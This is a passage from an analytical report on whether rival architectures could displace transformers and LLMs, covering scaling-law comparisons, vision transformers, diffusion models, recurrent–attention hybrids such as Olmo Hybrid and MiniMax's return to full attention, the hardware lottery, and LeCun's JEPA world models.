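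A likely reason is that the two architectures respond differently to scale. The evidence on this is less tidy than people often assume. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained LSTM language models on growing amounts of text and found that the prediction error, or loss, followed a power law:

loss = constant × (amount of text)^−0.066.

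Hestness and colleagues found that training a recurrent network on ten times as much text cut its loss by 14%. At that rate, halving the loss would take nearly 40,000 times as much text. The loss of a different kind of recurrent network fell at almost exactly the same rate. They concluded that a better architecture lowers the whole curve of loss against data but doesn't make it steeper, so researchers could compare architectures on small datasets and expect the ranking to hold on large ones.

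Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured an exponent of 0.095 for transformers, which would mean a 20% cut in loss for ten times as much text. The difference between 0.095 and 0.066 doesn't establish that the transformer's curve is steeper, because the two teams used different text, vocabularies and ways of dividing text into units. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs on their own data, which is a fairer comparison. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. This fits the LSTM's design, which keeps only a fixed-size summary of what it has read.

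In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues carried out the most direct test of the slopes by training LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating their curves to the amounts of computation used in 2023 gives the transformer an advantage in the hundreds. However, their largest models had under 30 million parameters, and the extrapolation is sensitive to small errors in the exponents. They also acknowledge that people have spent years learning to tune large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs.

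This doesn't really contradict Hestness and colleagues, whose language models were all recurrent. Gundlach and colleagues found that a 2017-style transformer and a modern one have nearly the same slope. Changes within an architecture seem to shift the curve without changing its slope much, while a change of architecture can change the slope. If so, small experiments are a poor way to spot a successor. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could look worse in every affordable test and still perform better at scale.

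### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

Something close to that happened with images. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2020) cut each picture into small squares and gave them to a transformer as if they were words. When trained on the 1.3 million pictures of the standard ImageNet set, the transformer was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million pictures, the two were about level. With 300 million, from a private Google collection, the transformer reached 88.55% on ImageNet, against 87.54% for the best comparable convolutional network, and pretraining took about a quarter as much computation.

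A convolutional network has built-in assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Both are roughly true, and the network doesn't have to learn them, which helps most when there are few training images. With enough images, a transformer learns the useful part of these assumptions without being constrained by the rest.

We can use two power laws to calculate how much scale a crossing of this kind needs. If the challenger's error is k times the incumbent's at today's scale, and its exponent is larger by g, the errors become equal when computation has grown by a factor of k^(1/g). A challenger that starts 20% worse needs 38 times as much computation if its exponent is larger by 0.05, and about 9,100 times as much if it is larger by only 0.02. Training budgets of notable models have been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the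 wait would be between two and three years in the first case and more than six in the second. The difference of 0.03 between the two cases is hard to measure in small experiments, but it determines whether the challenger needs funders who will wait more than six years.

Convolutional networks then caught up. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), Liu and colleagues changed a standard convolutional network step by step to resemble a transformer, while keeping the convolutions. A modern training recipe alone raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%, and the redesign brought it to 82%, slightly ahead of a comparable transformer. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith and colleagues pretrained convolutional networks on about four billion pictures and reached 90.4%, similar to vision transformers trained with the same amount of computation. Part of the transformers' apparent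 advantage in architecture had therefore come from better training methods and much more data. The amount of data vision transformers needed was not fixed either, since Touvron and colleagues had already made them competitive in late 2020 using only the standard 1.3 million pictures.

Image generation is another clear case of an initially weaker method overtaking the leading one. For several years the best programs for generating images were generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed the diffusion model in 2015. It learns to remove noise from a picture a little at a time, so that it can eventually start from pure noise. Its early pictures were poor, and making one took many passes through the network, while an adversarial network needed only one. But its training was stable, and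 its results were more varied. Ho, Jain and Abbeel improved the method in 2020. Dhariwal and Nichol's (2021) diffusion model was still slower than the best adversarial network but beat it on 256-pixel ImageNet pictures, scoring 4.59 against 6.95 on a measure where lower is better.

| Transition (and level) | Initial gap | Compensating advantage | Cause of the crossing | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
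| Neural networks over kernel methods in vision (deep learning) | Behind on photographs, about level on digits | Learned their own features | ImageNet and graphics chips | 23 from the first convolutional network, 3 from ImageNet |
| Neural over phrase-based translation (deep learning) | 3 to 5 BLEU for one network | One system, trained as a whole | Combined networks and a fix for rare words; later attention | 17 from the first attempt, under 1 from the first competitive results |
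| Transformers over recurrent networks (architecture) | None; 2 BLEU ahead | Fast parallel training | Already ahead at launch | 0, or 3 from the first use of attention in translation |
| Vision transformers over convolutional networks (architecture) | A few points with 1.3 million pictures | Fewer built-in assumptions | 300 million pictures | 0; level again within about 3 |
| Diffusion over adversarial networks (training method) | Much poorer pictures | Stable training, more variety | Better training objective, larger networks | 6 |

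### Methods that began weak and stayed weak

All five methods in the table succeeded, so the table has the same selection bias that critics found in Christensen's cases. Methods that failed are harder to list because people stop writing about them.

Capsule networks had a strong start as a challenger to convolutional networks. Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's inventors, had promoted the idea for years. A capsule is a group of units that represents a part of an object together with its position and angle, and it sends its output to the larger capsule that best matches its prediction about the whole object. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) reached a 0.25% error rate on handwritten digits, about as good as any method. On small color photographs, seven of their networks combined had an error rate of 10.6%, when the best convolutional networks were at about 3%. Nobody has since shown that capsules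 gain more from scale. Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, found that the operations capsules need ran very slowly on chips and software tuned for ordinary networks. Lock-in may therefore partly explain why capsules fell behind, and it is hard to tell from the results whether the idea is weak or the hardware was unsuited to it.

Spiking neural networks are an older candidate. Their units communicate by brief pulses, as neurons in the brain do, and in 1997 Wolfgang Maass called them the third generation of neural networks. Because a pulse either happens or doesn't, these networks are awkward to train by adjusting weights in small steps. They use little power on special chips, which is the kind of secondary advantage that Christensen's mechanism requires. But after almost thirty years they remain a specialty, and conventional networks still hold the main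 market.

Other examples are hierarchical temporal memory, a theory of the brain's cortex that the company Numenta began turning into software in 2005, and the neural Turing machine of 2014, a network with a separate memory that was mostly limited to toy problems. Counting these four failures and the four winners that began weaker, half of all weak challengers would have succeeded, but that figure mainly reflects which names people remember. In a more systematic search, Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015) had a computer test more than ten thousand variants of recurrent networks. The best of them beat the standard designs on some tasks but not on all. These were small variations within one architecture, so they aren't challengers as this report uses the term, but they suggest that a new design is rarely better.

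### The bitter lesson

The best-known attempt to identify winning methods in advance is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. He argues that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile computation gets cheaper, and a general method that can use more of it eventually wins by a wide margin. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of positions beat programs designed to imitate a grandmaster's reasoning, and he describes similar outcomes in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

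The lesson explains why the winning method often begins weaker. Built-in knowledge helps most when data and computation are scarce, which is when people first compare the methods. AlexNet learned the features that people had been designing by hand, and neural translation did without the separate components of earlier systems. Vision transformers fit the pattern best, because built-in assumptions visibly help less as the number of training images grows.

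The usual objection to Sutton's lesson is that it identifies the winning methods only in hindsight. Phrase-based translation was once the general method that learned from data, and it had beaten systems of handwritten grammar rules, so someone applying Sutton's argument in 2010 would have had good reason to bet on it. Transformers overtook recurrent networks, which are about equally general, because they were better suited to the chips of the day. Learning from data doesn't set the winners apart either, since spiking networks and capsule networks do it too. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that convolutional networks succeeded partly because people had built in the assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture. In his view, human ingenuity has moved into the design of the network.

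The objection seems right about the essay as people normally use it. Both sides of the debate over LLMs can cite the essay in support, because LLMs use huge amounts of computation but learn mostly from text people wrote. Sutton himself has criticized them for depending on human knowledge instead of learning from their own experience.

A narrower version of the lesson can be tested in advance. If the lesson is correct, a future winner should narrow the gap with the leading method as both get more data and computation, even while its scores are still worse. Researchers can check this by training both methods at four or five sizes. The vision transformer would have passed this test while it was still behind, and a capsule network that closed the gap with convolutional networks as both grew would be worth funding despite its poor scores. The test can give the wrong answer, because rates of improvement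 are hard to measure in small experiments and careful tuning may change them.

### How far these cases carry over to LLMs

Four of the five winners began weaker. Even if the five were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 28% to nearly 100%. The cases also aren't fully independent, because the new methods all overtook the old ones between 2012 and 2021, when data and graphics chips were becoming more plentiful for everyone. And because the share counts only methods that won, it doesn't give the chance that a particular weak method will win.

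The cases are more useful for judging the objection that LLM developers could simply absorb a rival's method. Incumbents quickly adopted parts of rival methods. Phrase-based systems added neural ranking, recurrent networks added attention, and convolutional networks adopted the transformer's training recipe. Only the convolutional networks remained competitive in performance by doing so. In the other two cases, the borrowed part proved to be the valuable one, and researchers soon discarded the rest.

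Some firms outlasted the methods they used. Google replaced its own phrase-based translation system, hired AlexNet's inventors by buying their small company in 2013, and employed the people who developed the transformer and the vision transformer. The firms that disappeared mostly sold one method and little else. Senator lists four leading companies of the expert-systems boom, none of which still exists, and the makers of special computers for AI programs lost to makers of cheaper general-purpose workstations, which had far more customers.

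LLMs differ from the earlier incumbents in how well they use extra data and computation. Kernel methods need a very large amount of computation when there are millions of examples, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of examples. Recurrent networks couldn't make full use of many chips at once. Each left a growing supply of data or computation partly unused, and the challenger won by using it. LLMs hold their place because they are so good at turning both into better performance. A new method could displace them by improving even faster as data and computation grow, or by making better use of a resource that LLMs use inefficiently. Many critics point to the enormous amount of text LLMs need compared with a child, which would matter more if good text became the scarce resource.

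## Challengers to the transformer within language models

The transformer's closest rivals also learn from text, so researchers can train a rival and a transformer on the same data and compare the results. If such a rival won, LLMs would remain the leading paradigm, but with a different architecture or training method. Most of these rivals aim to reduce the computation needed to process long texts.

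By 2023 researchers had published dozens of replacements for attention that required less computation, but none had displaced the ordinary transformer in more than a few niches. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) retested many proposed changes to the transformer under the same conditions and found that most brought no meaningful improvement.

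### Why long texts are expensive

When an LLM processes a token, attention compares it with every token so far, including itself. For a text of n tokens, the comparisons add up to 1 + 2 + … + n, or n(n + 1)/2. For long texts, doubling the length almost exactly quadruples the total, from about half a million comparisons for 1,000 tokens to two million for 2,000. The rest of the network does a fixed amount of computation per token, so attention accounts for little of the computation for a short email and most of it for a very long document.

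Memory use grows too. For each past token, an attention layer stores a key, which works like a label, and a value, which is the information filed under that label. A new token produces a query, and the layer mixes the stored values according to how well their keys match it. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, calculate how much one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model has to store for a text of about 32,000 tokens:

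| Type of layer | Memory needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 512 MB |
| Attention with keys and values shared between groups of heads | 128 MB |
| The same, limited to the latest 4,096 tokens | 16 MB |
| Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent layer | 1 MB |

The last figure stays the same however long the text gets. By contrast, the blog essay *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* estimates that a 70-billion-parameter transformer needs a store of roughly 320 gigabytes for a million tokens, more than most hardware can hold. It also cites a proof that attention can't be computed in much less than quadratic time if a widely believed mathematical conjecture is true. In that case, a challenger that needs much less computation has to compute something other than full attention.

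### Memory of a fixed size

Linear attention is the simplest alternative. Ordinary attention weights each past value by an exponential of the match between query q and key k. Linear attention replaces the exponential with a plain product, φ(k)·φ(q), where φ is some fixed or learned transformation. The query then comes out of the sum:

output = Σ vᵢ (φ(kᵢ)·φ(q)) = [Σ vᵢ φ(kᵢ)ᵀ] φ(q).

(This leaves out a normalizing factor.) The part in square brackets is a grid of numbers whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text. The network adds one term to it for each new token and can then discard the token, so processing the two-thousandth token takes no more computation than processing the second.

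The drawback of a fixed memory is that stored values can interfere with one another. If the network stores values A and B under keys that overlap by 0.3, a query for A returns A + 0.3B. Keys at right angles don't interfere, but keys made of 96 numbers, as in Merrill and colleagues' model, allow only 96 mutually perpendicular directions in each head (a layer has several heads, each with its own memory). A transformer stores every key and value separately, so it can retrieve a phone number from 20,000 tokens earlier, whereas a network with a fixed memory has to discard information before the question arrives.

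Newer designs differ mainly in how they clear old information from memory to make room for new. Lightning Attention weakens everything in memory by a fixed fraction at every token (*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, 2026). If it keeps 99% each time, information from 100 tokens ago is at 37% of its original strength, and information from 1,000 tokens ago is almost gone. State-space models come from control engineering, where a "state" summarizes a system's past. In the best-known one, Mamba (Gu and Dao, 2023), the current token determines how much of the state to keep and how much new information to add, so an unimportant word can leave the memory almost unchanged.

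Gated DeltaNet can also erase selectively. In the version that Merrill and colleagues use, the memory S changes at each token t according to

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − 2βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ,

where α and β are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the token. The factor α fades everything. The bracket affects only what the memory holds under the current key. When β is ½, it erases the old entry and makes room for the new value. When β is close to 1, it reverses the entry's sign, which lets the layer follow something that alternates, such as whether a light is on after a long series of switch presses. A transformer finds such tasks hard because it has to work through any number of updates with a fixed number of layers.

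All these designs are recurrent networks, like the LSTMs that the transformer displaced, but they don't have to process a training text one token at a time. Each update multiplies the old memory by something and then adds something, so two updates in a row amount to a single update of the same form. A chip can therefore combine neighboring updates in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and process 1,024 tokens in 10 rounds. LSTMs don't allow this because their gates depend on the previous output. Other modern recurrent networks include RWKV, whose developers had trained a 14-billion-parameter version by 2023, and xLSTM, from a group led by one of the LSTM's inventors.

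### Where purely recurrent models fall behind

In the best early comparison at a useful size, Waleffe and colleagues (2024) trained Mamba models and a transformer, each with 8 billion parameters, on the same text, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The Mamba models matched or beat the transformer on many standard tasks. They did worse on tasks that required learning from examples in the prompt or copying information from it, such as a number from a phone book.

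Merrill and colleagues isolated the difference with small artificial programs. In one test, the model had to report a variable's value after a series of updates. The recurrent network stayed nearly perfect at every length, while the transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the series grew. In a second test, the model had to recall one entry from a long list of zeros and ones. The transformer was nearly perfect, while the recurrent network got 83% right with 64 entries and 68% with 128, where guessing would score 50%. A third test combined the two skills by having the updates determine which entry to look up. The transformer and the recurrent network both got worse as this test became harder, but a hybrid with both kinds of layer solved it almost perfectly.

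Whether a purely recurrent model is weaker than a transformer depends on the measure. Merrill and colleagues found that, at up to a billion parameters, its average prediction loss was at least as good as a transformer's. But most words in ordinary text don't require exact recall of something thousands of tokens back, so a good average can hide a failure that would make the model useless for checking a contract. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) compared a hybrid with a matched transformer token by token and found a similar split. The hybrid was better overall, especially on content words such as nouns and verbs, but the transformer did about as well, and sometimes better, when the next token repeated earlier text or closed a bracket.

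### Hybrids

Since the two kinds of layer have opposite weaknesses, developers began combining them. In Waleffe and colleagues' comparison, a hybrid with a small share of attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. Several companies have since released hybrids with open weights. The gains in this table are the developers' own claims:

| Model | Recurrent or linear layers per attention layer | Reported gain |
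|---|---|---|
| Jamba (AI21, 2024) | 7 | 3 times the output of a comparable transformer on long texts |
| MiniMax-Text-01 (MiniMax, January 2025) | 7 | Texts of a million tokens or more |
| Qwen3-Next (Alibaba, September 2025) | 3 | Over 10 times the output on long texts, partly from other changes |
| Granite 4.0 (IBM, October 2025) | 9 | Over 70% less memory on long inputs |
| Kimi Linear (Moonshot AI, October 2025) | 3 | Up to 6 times faster generation at a million tokens |
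| Olmo Hybrid (Allen Institute for AI, 2026) | 3 | Same exam score from 49% fewer training tokens |

Kimi Linear's layout has already become something of a template, and *FG²-GDN* (2026) used it in its experiments. A hybrid's memory use still grows with the text, but more slowly. With three recurrent layers for each attention layer, the same memory holds a text about four times as long as in a model with only attention layers, and with seven, about eight times as long.

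Most of these claims come from comparisons of models that differ in several ways at once. Merrill and colleagues came closer to a controlled test. They started from Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter transformer in which three quarters of the attention layers see only the latest 4,096 tokens. They replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet, kept full attention in the other quarter, and trained the resulting hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens with nearly the same settings. The two models train at about the same speed, so training them on the same number of tokens takes roughly the same computation. The hybrid needed 49% fewer tokens to match Olmo 3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 35% fewer to reach the same loss on web text.

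These are some of their results, in percent. The first four rows are from after a second phase of training on selected data, and the last two from after training on long texts, with the same extension method for both models:

| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 36.6 | 43.1 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 65.9 | 68.6 |
| Programming tasks | 32.1 | 32.9 |
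| LBPP (a separate programming test) | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| RULER (finding information), 4,000 tokens | 95.8 | 92.8 |
| RULER, 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 76.9 |

The hybrid does worse at finding information in short texts and better in long ones. It was also behind on programming until the second phase of training, so an earlier comparison would have shown it to be weaker there too.

To estimate how the advantage changes with size, Merrill and colleagues trained models of 60 million to a billion parameters and fitted the usual equation for the loss,

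loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. They couldn't distinguish the exponents of the two architectures. The clear difference was in B, which was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. That looks like a 12% improvement, but with β at 0.22, getting the last term down to the same value takes the transformer (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as many tokens. They project that the hybrid's saving grows from 1.3 times at a billion parameters to 1.9 times at 70 billion. The second figure is a long extrapolation, and at one large computing budget they examined, the uncertainty in the difference in loss was wide enough to include zero.

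Even if the projection is right, the advantage is modest. Training budgets are growing fourfold a year, so a twofold saving equals about six months of growth. Gundlach and colleagues found a gap of 8 to 29 times between LSTMs and transformers, and it widened with scale. On these figures, moving from a transformer to a hybrid looks more like improving an architecture than replacing it.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

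The Chinese company MiniMax had gone further with hybrids than almost anyone. Its MiniMax-Text-01 has 456 billion parameters, about 46 billion of them active for each token, and uses Lightning Attention in seven of every eight layers. But in October 2025 the company released M2, a 230-billion-parameter model with full attention in every layer.

Users asked why MiniMax had gone back to full attention. MiniMax (2025) explained that in small experiments its hybrid had matched full attention on the standard tests of the time, including MMLU. At larger scale, where proponents of a new method hope it will gain on the old one, the hybrid had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning. This kind of reasoning uses the answer to one question to look up the next, such as finding out who signed a contract and then who that person's manager was. The developers built a test for this weakness and improved the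 hybrid until it passed, but they couldn't tell whether passing would still indicate good multi-hop reasoning in a bigger model.

Standard exams are a poor test of a model's memory. In *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) restricted existing transformers to the first four tokens and the latest 60, without further training. The models kept 93% of their MMLU score on average, so matching a transformer on MMLU reveals very little about a hybrid's memory. But on arithmetic word problems, which require the model to write out its steps, one 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 75.6% to zero, and recovered to only 41.7% with a window of 512 tokens.

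MiniMax has not published figures showing how much worse its linear-attention hybrid was at multi-hop reasoning. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) does compare full-attention M2 with a different hybrid, in which some layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. On MMLU, the two versions scored 85.5 and 85.6. On a test of finding the most common words in a text, both scored 99 at 32,000 tokens, but at 128,000 full attention scored 90 and the hybrid 72. The hybrid was also worse at fixing real software bugs (50.2 against 54.7), but better at some shorter tasks, such as acting as a shop's customer-service agent (67.5 against 62.3).

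These results conflict less with those from Olmo Hybrid than they seem to. MiniMax tested window layers, which Merrill and colleagues replaced in Olmo 3 with something better. It also converted a model already trained with full attention, and says that the patterns a model uses for retrieval form early in training and are hard to change later. But Merrill and colleagues' one closely matched comparison at 7 billion parameters was with Olmo 3, which has full attention in only a quarter of its layers. The other released transformers of similar size that they tested were less comparable. M2 also took about seven times as much training computation as Olmo Hybrid, judging by active parameters and tokens, so a weakness that appears only at M2's scale would not have shown up in Olmo Hybrid.

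*Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025), a blog post by a researcher whose team was building hybrids, objected to readers who took MiniMax's explanation as proof that more efficient attention had failed. It argued that the company had not claimed this, and MiniMax's post supports that reading. MiniMax expected more efficient attention to become more useful as texts grew longer and chips improved more slowly, and it listed the better data, tests and software needed first.

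MiniMax's next model, M3, reduces computation with sparse attention, a form of attention that compares each token with only a selection of the earlier ones. The company previewed M3 in May 2026. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that its predecessor, M2, used full attention, which requires more computation. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) relays the company's figures of 9.7 times faster reading and 15.6 times faster writing for texts of a million tokens. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss also limits attention to a short window of tokens in alternate layers, with full attention in the others. If such methods hold up, the transformer will have gained much of the challengers' main advantage without any recurrent layers.

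Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues found that simple windows also compete well with linear attention when developers convert a finished transformer. A 64-token window had the best average score in 9 of 11 comparisons on short tests, although the converted models had needed further training on up to 40 billion tokens. On a test of finding a fact in 4,000 tokens, a 128-token window succeeded 12.6% of the time, against 0% and 0.2% for two linear conversions, but all these rates are too low to be useful in practice. The comparison excludes hybrids with full-attention layers and models that used linear attention from the start, which the researchers accept may do better.

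### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models change the training method and the order in which text is generated. During training, a program hides a random share of a text's tokens, from a few to all of them, and the network learns to predict the hidden ones from the rest. To generate text, the network starts with a block of blanks, predicts all of them, keeps the predictions to which it assigns the highest probability, and repeats the process for the remaining blanks. Most of these models use a transformer, so their success would displace next-token prediction but not the transformer.

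The compensating advantage is speed. An ordinary LLM needs 500 passes through the network to write 500 tokens, while a diffusion model might need 50. But the diffusion model chooses the tokens within each pass independently of one another. Suppose the next two words should be "New York" or "San Diego", with equal probability. Filling both blanks at once gives "New Diego" or "San York" half the time. More passes reduce such errors but also reduce the speed advantage.

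In 2025 Google reported that its experimental model Gemini Diffusion generated 1,479 tokens a second. In Google's own comparison, it roughly matched the small, fast Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite at writing short programs (89.6% against 90.2%) but did much worse on graduate-level science questions (40.4% against 56.5%). LLaDA, an open diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, performs about as well as Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size, according to *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. It also did better than GPT-4o at recalling lines of poetry in reverse order, which is hard for a model trained only to predict forwards. LLaDA 2.0, with 100 billion parameters, is the largest open diffusion model I would count as a serious test of scale, and its developers made it by converting an ordinary LLM.

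*Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (Nie et al., 2024) found that a diffusion model needed about 16 times as much computation as an ordinary one to reach the same loss. The two improved at similar rates as they grew, so diffusion would not catch up through scale alone. Diffusion does better when text is scarce. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of model on the same limited text many times over. Ordinary models gained little after about four passes through the data, but diffusion models kept improving for many more and eventually overtook them. Each pass hides different tokens, so a diffusion model gets a new prediction task from the same text. This advantage could matter more than speed if developers run out of good text before they run out of chips.

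### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if other ideas are better. She also warned that specialized chips make it more expensive to try anything unusual. This lock-in strongly favors transformers. Graphics chips are extremely good at multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of what a transformer does. Engineers have also spent years on transformer software such as FlashAttention (2022), which computes exact attention with much less traffic to and from the chip's memory. A startup called Etched has announced a chip that runs only transformers.

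MiniMax's list of problems shows where this hurts a challenger. Many linear designs leave a chip's processors waiting for data, even during training. Serving the model to users is harder still:

- Companies save money by reusing the stored keys and values when many requests begin with the same text. A transformer's store can be cut off at any token and reused, but a recurrent memory blends everything together, so the software has to save copies at chosen points.
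- A small model often drafts several tokens for the large one to check. If the large model rejects some, a transformer deletes their entries, whereas a recurrent network has to go back to an earlier copy of its memory.
- Rounding numbers to fewer digits saves memory, but a recurrent network keeps rewriting the same numbers, so the errors can build up.

MiniMax thought all three problems were solvable. They resemble the missing complementary technologies that delayed new lithography machines, and the missing pieces here are software, which engineers can write much faster than anyone can build a new kind of chip.

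Researchers can also redesign a challenger to suit existing chips. In 2024, Dao and Gu redesigned Mamba so that most of its work became matrix multiplication, which graphics chips do best. This made its core layer two to eight times faster. Merrill and colleagues adjusted the dimensions of their hybrid and found that it trained slightly faster than Olmo 3. Such designs can use the chips, data centers and much of the software already used for transformers, so the hardware lottery now seems a fairly weak obstacle for hybrids.

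Hardware is a bigger obstacle for architectures that nobody has managed to rewrite for parallel training. Recurrent networks whose updates can't be combined in pairs remain slow to train, and few people will pay to test them with a hundred billion parameters. The challengers that get large tests are therefore the ones that use chips most like the transformer does.

### Transformer and post-transformer advocates

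On May 5, 2026, the startup Pathway held a public debate in San Francisco, staged as a mock boxing match and judged by applause. Pathway's *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers* (2026) lists Łukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the transformer, against Adrian Kosowski of Pathway, Mathias Lechner of Liquid AI and Llion Jones of Sakana AI, another co-inventor. All three challengers work for companies that develop alternatives, so they have both expertise and a commercial interest.

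Kaiser and Jones, two of the transformer's co-inventors, seem to share some doubts about it. Kaiser reports that AI coding tools have made his research ten times more productive, but in an interview for Unsupervised Learning's *AI Research Legend's Honest Assessment of Where We Are*, he was unsure whether transformers can generalize as people do. Jones argues in *He Co-Invented the Transformer. Now* (2025) that the transformer's success may be keeping the industry in a rut. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* reports that Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI depends on transformers, has said he would bet that another architecture will bring as big a gain as transformers brought over LSTMs. The essay also cites a survey that found no non-transformers among the top ten models on any major benchmark.

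Jones's complaint is hard to test with the experiments described so far. Hybrids show that researchers can still improve on the transformer while staying close to it. If the field is in a rut, the neglected ideas would be ones further from the transformer that never got enough computation to look good.

### Whether a hybrid displaces the transformer

Attention layers are already a minority in many hybrid language models, but developers can't yet remove them without losing exact recall. The linear recurrent layers do more than save compute. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that they help build the query that the attention layers use to look up information. Because each type of layer depends on the other, hybrids are a case of absorption rather than displacement.

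Hybrids also have limits. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves that, to chain lookups together, a hybrid block that reads only a few stored entries at a time needs memory that grows at least as fast as the square root of the problem's size. It proposes letting the attention layers read their stored entries several times in a row, which adds more attention. The proof concerns idealized models, but it points to the same weakness that MiniMax reported.

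Attention's share of the layers in hybrid LLMs has not fallen consistently as designs have improved, which is evidence against recurrence gradually displacing it. Jamba and MiniMax-Text-01 used one attention layer in eight, Granite 4.0 uses one in ten, and Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Olmo Hybrid use one in four. In translation, attention went from an addition to recurrent networks in 2014 to the basis of the architecture in 2017. Nearly as much time has passed since Jamba, and developers of hybrid LLMs still keep attention layers.

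## Challengers to large language models as a whole

A hybrid or a diffusion language model still gets most of its ability from predicting human text. Some researchers think relying on text is the mistake. Yann LeCun wants AI to learn by predicting the physical world, while David Silver and Richard Sutton want it to learn by trial and error. Steven Byrnes expects an algorithm like the one in the brain's cortex, and Gary Marcus would combine neural networks with explicit symbols. Any of these could displace LLMs as a class if it worked well enough, but they are harder to judge than a new language model architecture because they learn from different data than LLMs and mostly do different jobs.

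### LeCun's world models

A video of a busy street contains a lot that nobody could predict. A model can learn that an approaching car will stop at a red light, but not how each leaf on the trees behind it will move. A model that has to predict every pixel wastes effort on the leaves. LeCun's design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) of 2022, predicts only a compressed description of what comes next. Training has three steps:

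1. An encoder network E turns the visible part of a video, x, into a list of numbers.
2. A second encoder E′ does the same with a hidden or later part, y.
3. A predictor P guesses the second list from the first, and training reduces the error ‖P(E(x)) − E′(y)‖².

The error falls if the encoders leave out whatever P can't predict, and LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* describes this removal of unpredictable detail as central to the design. The error would fall to zero if the encoders gave every video the same description. Developers commonly guard against this "collapse" by making E′ a slowly changing copy of E.

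When the system controls a robot, its predictor also takes a proposed action as input. The system encodes a picture of the goal, predicts the outcomes of many possible series of actions, and carries out the first action of the series whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal. It then observes the new state and repeats the process.

LeCun has also argued that LLMs accumulate errors because they commit to one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, a 500-token answer would be right 0.7% of the time. But the formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, and reasoning models often recover by checking their work and starting again.

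The best demonstration of JEPA in robotics is probably V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) built at Meta with LeCun. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on about 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. In two laboratories absent from its training data, it moved a cup to a chosen place in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. Octo, a model trained to imitate human control of robots, succeeded in 15% and 10%. These tasks are easy by factory standards, and V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each movement.

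Researchers have also given JEPA models and LLMs some of the same tests. Garrido and colleagues (2025), also at Meta, showed models pairs of videos in which one broke a physical law, for example because an object vanished behind a screen. On one set of clips, an earlier JEPA model identified the impossible video 98% of the time, while LLMs that accept video scored close to chance. However, those LLMs dated from 2024. On a harder set of clips that Meta researchers made later in 2025, most models of both kinds did little better than guessing.

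In December 2025, LeCun and some of the engineers who joined AMI Labs published VL-JEPA, a newer model that answers questions about pictures and video. According to LeMagIT, it has 1.6 billion parameters and does about as well as the best conventional models with 2 billion, while using 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. This is more a gain in efficiency than in ability. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported the theory behind JEPA but showed that current models are still brittle.

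Most products sold as "world models" instead generate video that responds to the user's actions, so they do predict in full what the viewer will see. Odyssey opened one of these, Odyssey-3, to the public in October 2026. Inc. Russia reports that it scored 66.1 on a test of physical realism, but in that run a selection method chose one of eight videos generated for each task. Without the selection, it averaged 63.4 over four runs. Odyssey says that a system built on the model controlled robot arms after a few dozen hours of demonstrations and recovered from failed grasps, which the demonstrations didn't include. A controller trained on about two hours of play in one video game worked in another without further training.

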